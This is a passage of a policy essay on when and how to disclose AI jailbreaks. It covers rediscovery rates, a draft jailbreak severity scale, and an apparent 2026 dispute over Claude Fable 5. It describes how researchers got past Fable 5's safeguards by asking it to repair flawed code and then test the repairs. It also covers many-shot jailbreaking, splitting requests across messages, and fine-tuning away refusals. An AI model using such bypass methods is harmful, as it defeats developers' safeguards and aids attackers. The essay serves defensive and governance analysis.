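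*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in widely used software. It found that 12.7 per cent had more than one independent discoverer. The share ranged from 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for its Android operating system. These are shares of all recorded flaws, not yearly rates, so they can't go straight into the formula. Herr and colleagues lowered their original figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because many of the duplicates came from Google's automated testing.

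They also found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, within a few days of each other after everyone had missed it for years. People seem to search the same places at the same time, perhaps because they have the same new tools or have read the same research. Jailbreaks could follow this pattern when a new model comes out and thousands of people start testing it. If so, a jailbreak that a researcher finds in the first week may be more likely to be found soon by others than one found a year later.

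Both studies count only public discoveries and miss those that attackers keep secret, so the true rate of rediscovery must be higher by an unknown amount. Ablon and Bogart point out that the flaws found by two groups searching in secret might overlap more with each other than with publicly known flaws if the groups use similar methods, or less if each group needs only a few flaws in any one target.

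AI has probably made these figures out of date too. Trail of Bits, a security company, reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing campaign for the compression library zlib in a single day. Fuzzing tests a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs, and building such a campaign once took skilled researchers weeks. Faster searching shortens the time that any flaw stays secret. AI may also make rediscovery more common, because people who give the same job to the same model are likely to get similar answers. The same could happen with jailbreaks if researchers and attackers use the same models to write them.

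### What nobody has measured for jailbreaks

No comparable study of jailbreak lifetimes seems to exist. Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that a great deal of effort goes into measuring what models can do, and almost none into measuring whether their safeguards hold.

*aiXamine* reports resistance scores that allow a very rough estimate of how quickly an attack loses effectiveness as new models are released. If the automated procedure PAIR lost effectiveness steadily between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about 15 months apart, its success rate halved about every 8 months. The same calculation gives about 4 months for the two Claude models and 13 for the two Grok models. For halving times in this range, an attacker's best delay can be anywhere from zero to more than a year, so the estimates don't show whether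 attackers have good reason to wait. They also rest on only two models per developer, and a single fixed prompt would probably lose effectiveness faster than PAIR.

Davies's figures come from repeated testing, but they measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, not how long it keeps working. A jailbreak that takes 7 hours to find could stop working the next day or still work three releases later.

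Measuring the half-life directly wouldn't be difficult in principle. A testing group could keep a set of jailbreaks secret, try all of them on every new model, and analyse the results as Ablon and Bogart analysed exploits. Developers may already have much of the data, since OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier periods. Publishing only the survival rates would reveal little to attackers.

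The other quantities are harder to measure. Estimating *k* requires counting how many people used a technique before and after publication, and only the company running the model can see most of that use. For open-weight models, nobody can see it. The rate at which attackers find techniques on their own is even harder to measure, because the attackers it is most important to count keep their discoveries secret.

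## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged now?

Developers and governments may have only days or hours to decide how serious a reported jailbreak on a widely used model is, so they can't wait for good data on how long jailbreaks last. They mostly look at what the jailbreak can do now. In 2026, the main argument was over how much that adds to the tools attackers already have.

### Marginal risk

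This comparison with existing tools measures marginal risk, an idea that became prominent in 2024 during a dispute over whether developers should release open-weight models. Some researchers had shown that such models would answer questions about making pathogens. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that such a demonstration means little unless someone also checks what the same person could have learned without the model, for instance from a web search. They found too little research to say how much risk open models added in fields such as hacking and biological weapons.

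The main objection to judging models this way, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledged for gpt-oss, is that the baseline rises with each release, so no single release ever appears to add enough risk to justify stopping it. Jailbreaks raise a similar problem. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and attackers can jailbreak both. Each company can truthfully say that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because the other model offers the same help. But attackers would lose that help if both companies fixed their models.

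Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one company or one government order can achieve alone. Withdrawing a model protects nobody if attackers can do the same things with another model. This point was central to the argument when the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had repeatedly said models of this class were too good at hacking for public release. Anyone who completely removed Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have such a model.

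Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of those safeguards within days. Anthropic later showed their report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to search the code for security problems but would repair it, and the researchers then worked by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as a number of identified flaws and, in one case, code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe the same output, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

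Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

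On June 12 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The government had never before used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in wide public use.

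Officials were worried about the abilities that the safeguards restricted. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's capability level, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency reviewed the matter and believed Fable 5's safeguards could be removed.

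They also complained about Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and said that officials had given Anthropic no details. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but nobody has made the evidence public.

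The jailbreak may not have been the only cause. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that the marginal risk was low because the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Dozens of security experts made a similar case in an open letter. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they considered models of this class good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Most of them can't have based this on Amazon's report, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside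 expert who had read it. Moussouris went further and argued that the behaviour was not a real bypass, since defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair.

Anthropic then tested the claim about other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report and could check the result themselves.

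These tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers obtained nothing new from Fable 5. They are weaker evidence about what the technique can do, because the flaws were easy to find. A technique that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find flaws that no other model can. Anthropic and the government were partly comparing different things. Anthropic compared the output in the report with that of other models, whereas officials compared Mythos's full ability with that of other models. Testing the same technique on much harder flaws would have been the best way to find out which comparison mattered.

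Anthropic answered that the technique had only got requests in a "safety margin" past its classifiers, which deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic mainly wants to stop a model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and does not object to it finding flaws that they can. Marginal risk therefore also affects which requests the safeguards should stop, and these will change as other models improve.

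Even so, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would stop the rest of the jailbreak family. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so to some extent it made the model worse for defenders, as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

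The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### Anthropic's draft scale

During the dispute, neither side could point to an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only hacking and scores a jailbreak on four axes.

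| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
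| Discoverability | It is already public, or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it confidential |

Capability gain depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out, so the jailbreak scores lower.

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The total therefore works somewhat like the formula for expected harm, in which ease of weaponisation and discoverability would mostly affect use. Zero has no logarithm, so a special rule applies when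 capability gain is 0. The scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials already contain it.

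Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the four axes understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: the model has produced something severe enough to need a response on its own, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model; or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others. The rule against lowering the level makes it harder for a developer to explain away an inconvenient result, but it applies only within a single assessment, and a later one can produce a lower level.

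Keeping a jailbreak technique secret can reduce its severity score. This is reasonable if attackers would not find the technique themselves, but the score could be far too low if the technique is easy to rediscover.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's severity level can change over time. If someone had jailbroken a model then and used it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Doing the same thing today would give a capability gain of 0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the level would fall to CJS-0.

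A capability gain of 0 is the correct score for finding Log4Shell again, but the ability to make such a discovery is still valuable. A model that could have found Log4Shell before anyone else might find other unknown flaws today, and those would score 0 only if other tools could find them too. A current model may also remember Log4Shell from its training data, in which case finding it again doesn't show how well the model can search.

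Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment. As those tools improve, a jailbreak's score on an unchanged model can only fall, but the score can rise if the jailbreak also works on a more capable successor. In the invented example below, the difficulty of finding a flaw runs from 1 to 10, and the same jailbreak works on a model and its successor.

| Time of assessment | Hardest flaw the jailbroken model can find | Hardest flaw other tools can find | Capability gain |
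|---|---|---|---|
| Today, current model | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| On release of the successor | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| A year after that release | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Log4Shell corresponds to the fall between the second and third rows. A technique that looks harmless today could follow the rise between the first and second rows. Anthropic's draft has no axis for that possibility and doesn't require anyone to rescore old jailbreaks when a stronger model comes out.

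More recent work has not obviously filled this gap. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. None of these criteria accounts for successor models unless assessors include a forecast in the capability gain.

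### Other ways to score a jailbreak

While Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed different criteria for government use. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, how dangerous the released content is, how many people could obtain the technique, and its "depth". Depth is whether the jailbreak works only for a single question and answer, for a longer conversation, or for an agent working through a long task.

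Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, though a shallow jailbreak would probably score lower for capability gain. Depth is useful to know because it can change quickly. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. A severity score from the first day could have been too low by the end of the week, without any change to the model.

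The severity of a jailbreak also depends on where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in the second case, but Anthropic's axes would not distinguish between the two.

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that organisations relied too much on CVSS to decide what to fix first, because a base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and how exposed the affected system is. The US government has since stopped using CVSS to set federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days,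 so security scores can include forecasts. But EPSS draws on extensive records of real attacks, and researchers have nothing comparable for jailbreaks.

Who does the scoring also matters. A company that fears losing its newest model has a strong reason to find that a jailbreak adds little. Developers already dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report to them, and decide alone when to update their safeguards, according to Gleave and co-authors in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

 

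CNAS would have government agencies judge severity by reproducing each reported attack, trying variants of it and testing it on other companies' models. Such tests would have resolved much of the dispute over Fable 5. But the government had its own quarrel with Anthropic, and Senator Mark Warner publicly questioned whether security concerns were really behind the export controls. An assessor independent of both the government and Anthropic would be easier to trust.

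### When no fix is near

Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the level of a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, which is the closest it comes to considering the future. Many-shot jailbreaking might have qualified in early 2024, because it exploits a model's ability to learn from examples and the first attempts to train it away failed. This discretion covers how long a technique may last, but not how much more the technique could extract from a stronger model.

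It is also unclear whether assessors could use this discretion for a jailbreak that gives attackers no added capability today. Anthropic lets them raise a calculated level, but its scoring stops when capability gain is 0. If they cannot override this rule, a jailbreak on a weak model stays at CJS-0 even if it is public, easy to use, effective for every kind of attack and impossible to fix soon.

Assessors who stop early also don't have to record the other three scores, which would help predict what the jailbreak could do on a successor model. They could score all four axes with little extra work. The developer would then know which old jailbreaks to try first on its next model, before releasing it.

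## Should disclosure be judged by today's models or by those expected later?

Severity scales mostly leave out later models, but researchers often consider them when deciding whether to publish a technique. Some publish early because they expect later models to be more dangerous and want the weakness fixed by then. Others hold back because attackers would still have the technique when those models arrive.

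Two cases help test the arguments. One is a jailbreak on a closed model, which the developer can block for every user at once. The other is a fine-tuning method that removes refusal training from open-weight models. Nobody can block this method on copies people have already downloaded.

### Publishing while models are weak

In April 2024 Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that uses a long series of invented examples to override a model's safety training. The attack was hard to fix, and Anthropic hoped that wider knowledge of it would speed up a defence. It also wanted companies and researchers to get used to sharing such weaknesses, and had already told academics and competitors about this one in confidence. Anthropic thought someone else would probably find the attack soon, because it was simple and researchers had already studied shorter versions.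 It also thought that the models of the day did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks but that future ones might, so it was a good time to work on jailbreaks.

This last reason relies on a judgement that current models are too weak for publication to do much harm, and a forecast that later ones will be strong enough to make an early fix valuable. If Anthropic had expected models to stop improving, it would have had much less reason to hurry.

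For a jailbreak on a closed model, the argument is fairly strong, and events since then mostly fit it. Ackerman and Panickssery had a promising defence about a year later, and another year passed before any model could complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company network. It is harder to tell how much publication contributed to the defence. Anthropic had briefed other developers and put some defences in place before it published, and Panickssery had worked on the original paper, so the defence might have appeared anyway. Publication probably most helped people outside that group, such as academics without contacts at the large companies.

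The likelihood that someone else will soon find an attack is a weaker reason to publish it if that person is another researcher. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ignore the possibility that a colleague will publish the same thing, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every researcher could use the others as an excuse to publish.

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, made a similar case for publishing a whole class of jailbreaks. They studied harmful requests that had been put into a different form with the same meaning, for example by translating them or splitting them over several messages. Safety training often failed to carry over from one form to another. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus in their text experiments, 41.7 per cent worked only when split over several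 messages and 8.3 per cent only as a single message.

They published a defence along with the attacks. It has a model rewrite each request in plain English, and blocks the original if the model refuses the rewritten version. Against the two image-based attacks that had worked best on GPT-4o, it cut the success rate from 44 to 6 per cent. It also raised the share of harmless requests wrongly refused from 13 to 17 per cent. Shevlane and Dafoe had suggested such extra work on defensive tools as a way to make a publication help defenders more than attackers.

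Broomfield and colleagues argued that their jailbreaks added little danger because attackers could already remove safeguards in other ways, including fine-tuning. They also thought that language models could not yet do extreme harm on their own, so it was essential to fix these weaknesses before more capable systems came into use.

Both points have become weaker since 2025. Fine-tuning is no substitute for a jailbreak if the attacker needs a closed model whose developer doesn't offer fine-tuning. With their safeguards off, OpenAI's Astra models can now break into a hardened simulated network without human help, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak for a leading model can no longer assume that it will do no serious harm while the developer works on a fix. But today's models are still less dangerous than next year's, so if a jailbreak is going to become public anyway, it is better that this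 happens early.

These arguments give little reason to publish a fine-tuning method in full, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A warning can still persuade developers to try hostile fine-tuning on their next models before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. To see why that test is needed, they have to know that fine-tuning removes safeguards and roughly how little it costs. They don't need another team's recipe, and OpenAI used its own training methods for its test.

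### Using up the easy gains

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a different argument for openness, about scaffolds and the results of testing models inside them. He had helped start ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR.

Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models at the time. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on scaffolds, and scaffolds turned out to matter a great deal, a small investment in them could suddenly make powerful models much more capable. If people improved scaffolds earlier, the easy gains would come while models were still weak, and later progress would be slower.

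Christiano guessed that using better scaffolds to speed up AI progress by one day would slow later progress by half a day, though any figure from 0 to 0.9 days seemed reasonable to him. He also expected a day of preparation to be worth more later, perhaps twice as much for technical safety work and in many cases more, because researchers would be able to study systems close to the dangerous ones and governments would be paying more attention.

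These guesses fit together in a simple way. Let *c* be the number of days that come back later for each day lost now, and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. Speeding up scaffolds is then worthwhile if

*c × v > 1*

If *c* is 0.5 and *v* is 2, their product is 1 and the trade breaks even. If only a fifth of a day is recovered, later days must be worth more than five times as much as earlier ones for the trade to be worthwhile. Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up scaffolds, and strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way to improve safety.

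Christiano was more confident about the benefits of public understanding. A company that underestimates its models will probably spend too little on protecting them, and governments respond largely to evidence of what models can do. People who work with models every day already have a sense of their abilities, so outsiders learn the most from published tests. His "wild guess" was that the good done by sharing information about capabilities is five to ten times the harm done by speeding up AI.

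Christiano also thought that at any given level of ability, a smaller model with a scaffold is safer than a larger model, because people can read the steps that the scaffold passes from one part to the next. In a reply, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI safety, disagreed that better scaffolds make AI safer. Habryka expected developers to train agents on whole tasks, so that more of the planning would happen inside the model, where nobody can read it. But Habryka still thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good.

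Both have turned out partly right. Newer models do much of the planning that scaffolds used to do, as Habryka expected, but they still act through a loop of written commands and results that people can inspect.

Christiano worried mainly about AI systems taking control, and less about people misusing them, so the argument applies only loosely to attack techniques. The idea of using up easy gains does apply to fixable jailbreaks, since each weakness that a developer learns about and repairs is one fewer for attackers to use on a stronger model. It doesn't apply to publishing a fine-tuning method, which can work on the tenth open-weight model as well as on the first. Better public understanding is useful in both cases. A government considering rules for open-weight models should know how cheaply people can remove their safeguards, but it can learn this without seeing the training data.

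### A report with parts left out

ARC Evals had to make such a decision in 2023, when it published tests of how well language-model agents could carry out realistic tasks on their own. It left out the agents' complete transcripts and its more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses.

ARC Evals limited what it published even though its best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk. Its staff were on average sympathetic to Christiano's arguments, though less confident than he was, and they disagreed among themselves. ARC Evals also guessed that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved of publishing more. But some people who checked a draft for risks had significant concerns, and there had been little public debate to draw on, so it chose caution for the time being.

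Withholding something can make sense even when one's best guess favors releasing it, if wrongly withholding it is easier to correct than wrongly releasing it. ARC Evals could release the transcripts later if it had been too cautious, but it could never take them back once they were out. It also reduced the downsides of withholding them by letting safety researchers ask for access and by giving some of the material to AI companies and policymakers.

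ARC Evals knew from experience that its work could encourage others to build agents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's safety tests, included an account of the group's earlier evaluations. Toran Bruce Richards, who created Auto-GPT, a well-known early scaffold, said that reading this account had inspired him. The idea was therefore enough to get a capable programmer started, and removing transcripts would not have prevented that. ARC Evals thought that a project like Auto-GPT would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because the developers of LangChain, another tool for building agents, had started independently.

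Whether waiting helps depends on the technique. An old scaffold becomes safer to publish as better ones become freely available, and today's free scaffolds are probably better than any in the transcripts from 2023. A jailbreak becomes safer to describe once developers have fixed the weakness and retired the models it worked on. A fine-tuning method becomes more dangerous to publish, because it can do more harm with each stronger open-weight model. A researcher who waits for that risk to become minimal may never publish, unless the method becomes common knowledge first.

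### When defenders have no fix

Many arguments for openness in AI come from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the vendor time to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this works because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they often gain little from publication.

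Other fields don't have these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system. Publishing such methods was normal in computer security, the researcher's field, but locksmiths thought it was irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which a software update can't easily change. They describe criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, exploiting people's reliance on voices to recognise each other.

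This reason applies less well to a jailbreak on a closed model, because the developer can fix it centrally, much as a website's owner can fix a flaw in the site. The main difference is that the fix for a jailbreak may miss other jailbreaks in the same family or fail to carry over to a successor model.

Fine-tuning is a worse problem than the master key. A building's owner wants secure locks and can pay for new ones, but the person holding a downloaded model may be the attacker and want the safeguards gone. Nobody can withdraw a published technique, but if a developer fixes a jailbreak completely, its description becomes useless. A description of a fine-tuning method stays useful for as long as companies release open-weight models that it works on.

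Withholding a technique still does little good when it adds nothing to what is already public. Researchers have described how to fine-tune away refusals since 2023, so one more ordinary variant would hardly help an attacker. The decision is harder when a researcher defeats a new tamper-resistant safeguard. Publishing the method would expose any models already released with that safeguard, but saying nothing could lead other developers to rely on it when releasing stronger models. Reporting only that the safeguard fails would provide most of the warning with less risk, though other developers would have to take the result on trust.

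### Quantum attacks on encryption

Withholding also works only until someone else finds the same thing. When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Cryptographers face this problem over a longer period. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break much of the encryption in use today, so a better attack for such a machine is harmless when someone discovers it but may be very harmful later.

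In March 2026 a team from Google and several other organisations lowered the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic units) could do this in a few minutes. That is about a twentieth of the number of qubits previously thought necessary.

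The team withheld its circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would run. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets outsiders check that someone has a solution without seeing it. The proof showed that the team had a circuit of a stated size that performs the central step of the attack correctly on most inputs.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) urged the owners of vulnerable systems to change their encryption without delay. Defenders needed the estimate to plan that change, but not the circuits. Researchers normally keep a software flaw quiet until the vendor has had time to fix it. The team considered this flaw so hard to fix that the same principle justified withholding the attack itself. They added the proof because an estimate without evidence might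 have looked unscientific and could have damaged confidence in cryptocurrencies.

Google's circuits stayed secret for about two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, built circuits with similar resource requirements by combining ideas from the Google researchers' earlier papers. Gidney had designed the original circuits and knew that anyone could reproduce them this way. According to Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Schrottenloher's version of the full attack needed roughly 10 per cent fewer of the most resource-intensive operations, and he published the circuits and code openly.

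Others kept improving on the result. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that by October a circuit for the central step used only 893 qubits, compared with 1,175 in Google's smallest. The security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's proof software to forge a proof of a better result, as it describes in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the software, and its scientific claims still stood.

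Gidney expects other attempts of this kind to fail too. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. A ruthless attacker also learns from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly."

If large quantum computers are still years away, keeping a quantum attack secret for two months does almost nothing to hide it from the people who will eventually own those computers. The same problem applies to techniques that researchers withhold because future models could make them more dangerous. The techniques have to stay secret until those models arrive, and if attackers will probably discover them sooner, withholding them may mainly delay defenders.

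However, Google's secret was unusually easy to uncover, because the team announced that it had the circuits and had already published the main idea in another context. A discovery that nobody else knows about may stay secret for much longer. Many of the software exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied lasted for years.

Anthropic made a different choice in November 2026, after its unreleased Claude models found a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US cryptographic standards designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared drafts of the papers with the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November, and published them two weeks later for others to check.

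The attack is faster than older methods only in theory. According to a review group of cryptographers, it would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations to break the encryption in actual use. The group still thought it reasonable to expect improvements, but left open whether they would ever make the attack practical. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also saw no imminent danger but pointed out that researchers very often make such algorithms more efficient. He expected cryptographers to fall back on related methods that have less mathematical structure and need larger keys.

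This is a good case for early publication, because the attack is far from practical and defenders need time to adopt the alternatives. Even a short period of secrecy was harmful. Rumours spread for days that AI companies had found ways to break the security of the whole internet, and Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours began.

Encryption is only a partial guide to AI. Cryptographers know which systems a quantum computer would threaten and have replacements for many of them, but an AI developer may not know how to fix a family of jailbreaks. AI defenders may also have much less time than cryptographers between the first dangerous system and widespread misuse, because a new model can reach millions of people on its first day, while the first large quantum computers will probably belong to a few governments and companies.

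Google's approach would suit the fine-tuning test case better than the jailbreak one. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights could learn a lot from proof that a fine-tuning attack works, even without seeing the method. But a developer needs to see a jailbreak to fix it, so someone has to reveal it to at least that developer.

Abandoned cryptocurrency coins are somewhat like downloaded model weights, which developers can't update. If the owners have lost their keys, nobody can move the coins to safer encryption. Babbush and colleagues discuss laws under which someone could recover or destroy such coins before a thief takes them. These coins are visible on a public ledger, but a government would have no comparable way to find every private copy of an AI model.

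### How evaluators allow for later gains

Evaluators of AI models already make a forecast similar to the one disclosure requires, but they keep the model fixed and ask what later techniques might get out of it. Users will try many prompts and tools that the evaluators never thought of, and anyone who gets the weights, whether by stealing them or because the developer published them, can also fine-tune the model.

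METR's 2024 guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on its training, prompts and tools. Evaluators treat an ethical refusal as a spurious failure that is easy to fix, so they can remove the refusal and rerun the test, or count the attempt as a success. When a model lacks a skill, they try to improve it on a separate set of practice tasks, but they count any failures from missing skills in the final test as real failures.

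Evaluators then state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin is large enough to allow for further elicitation, larger scale and the passage of time. METR recommends checking these statements afterwards by asking another team to beat the result and by comparing the forecast with what the model later achieves. Evaluators can also try their methods on a model trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses because it had not tested the full procedure.

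Under these rules, a newly published jailbreak or fine-tuning attack should hardly change an estimate of what a model can do, because evaluators already assume the model's refusals will fail. A better scaffold or a larger computing budget could change the estimate considerably, as both did in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. A margin that allowed only for small improvements in prompting would have been far too narrow for those tests.

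OpenAI made this kind of allowance for gpt-oss when it used hostile fine-tuning tests to judge the model. But those tests showed only what one team could achieve with 2025 methods, and attackers can apply later methods to the same weights. A developer that releases weights should therefore leave a wider margin than one that can withdraw its model.

Even a generous margin of this kind covers only the model under test. A technique can also work on successor models, so anyone deciding whether to publish it has to allow for their greater ability. If METR's trend continues, time horizons will grow about 2.6-fold in six months, 7-fold in a year and 48-fold in two years. Harm may grow faster or slower than that, but a single test on today's best model doesn't measure any of that growth.

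For a fixable jailbreak, the forecast mainly has to cover the months until a fix arrives. The developer can then test the jailbreak on each successor before release, and correct the forecast if the fix has not carried over. The forecast for a fine-tuning method has no obvious end date, and nobody can make one like that with much confidence. The researcher could test the method on several existing models of increasing ability, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with five sizes of Llama 3, and see how quickly the dangerous ability it unlocks grows. That would be better evidence than a guess based on one model, but it could miss a sudden jump in an ability that none of today's open-weight models has.

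## What do researchers publish, withhold and report to developers?

Most researchers publish only some details of a technique. They give the developer more in private if they can find someone there who will listen.

### Five levels of detail

| What the researcher releases | What defenders get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | A reason to look for it, or to delay a release | Knowledge that a search can succeed |
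| Its general class | A way to test their own models for similar weaknesses | A place to start searching |
| Success rates on named models | Evidence of how urgent a fix is | A guide to the easiest target |
| The full method | The means to reproduce the attack and check a fix, including on later models | The same means, if they have the skill |
| Working prompts or code | Examples they can use at once to train a defence | An attack that takes almost no skill |

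Researchers often compromise by publishing a method and withholding the working prompts, as Fang and colleagues did with their hacking scaffold. This protects today's models better than later ones, because the prompts help attackers most on the day of publication, while the method usually stays useful for longer.

Researchers can tell developers more than they publish. Developers often need the exact prompts most, and researchers can send these privately without helping attackers.

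### What researchers have chosen

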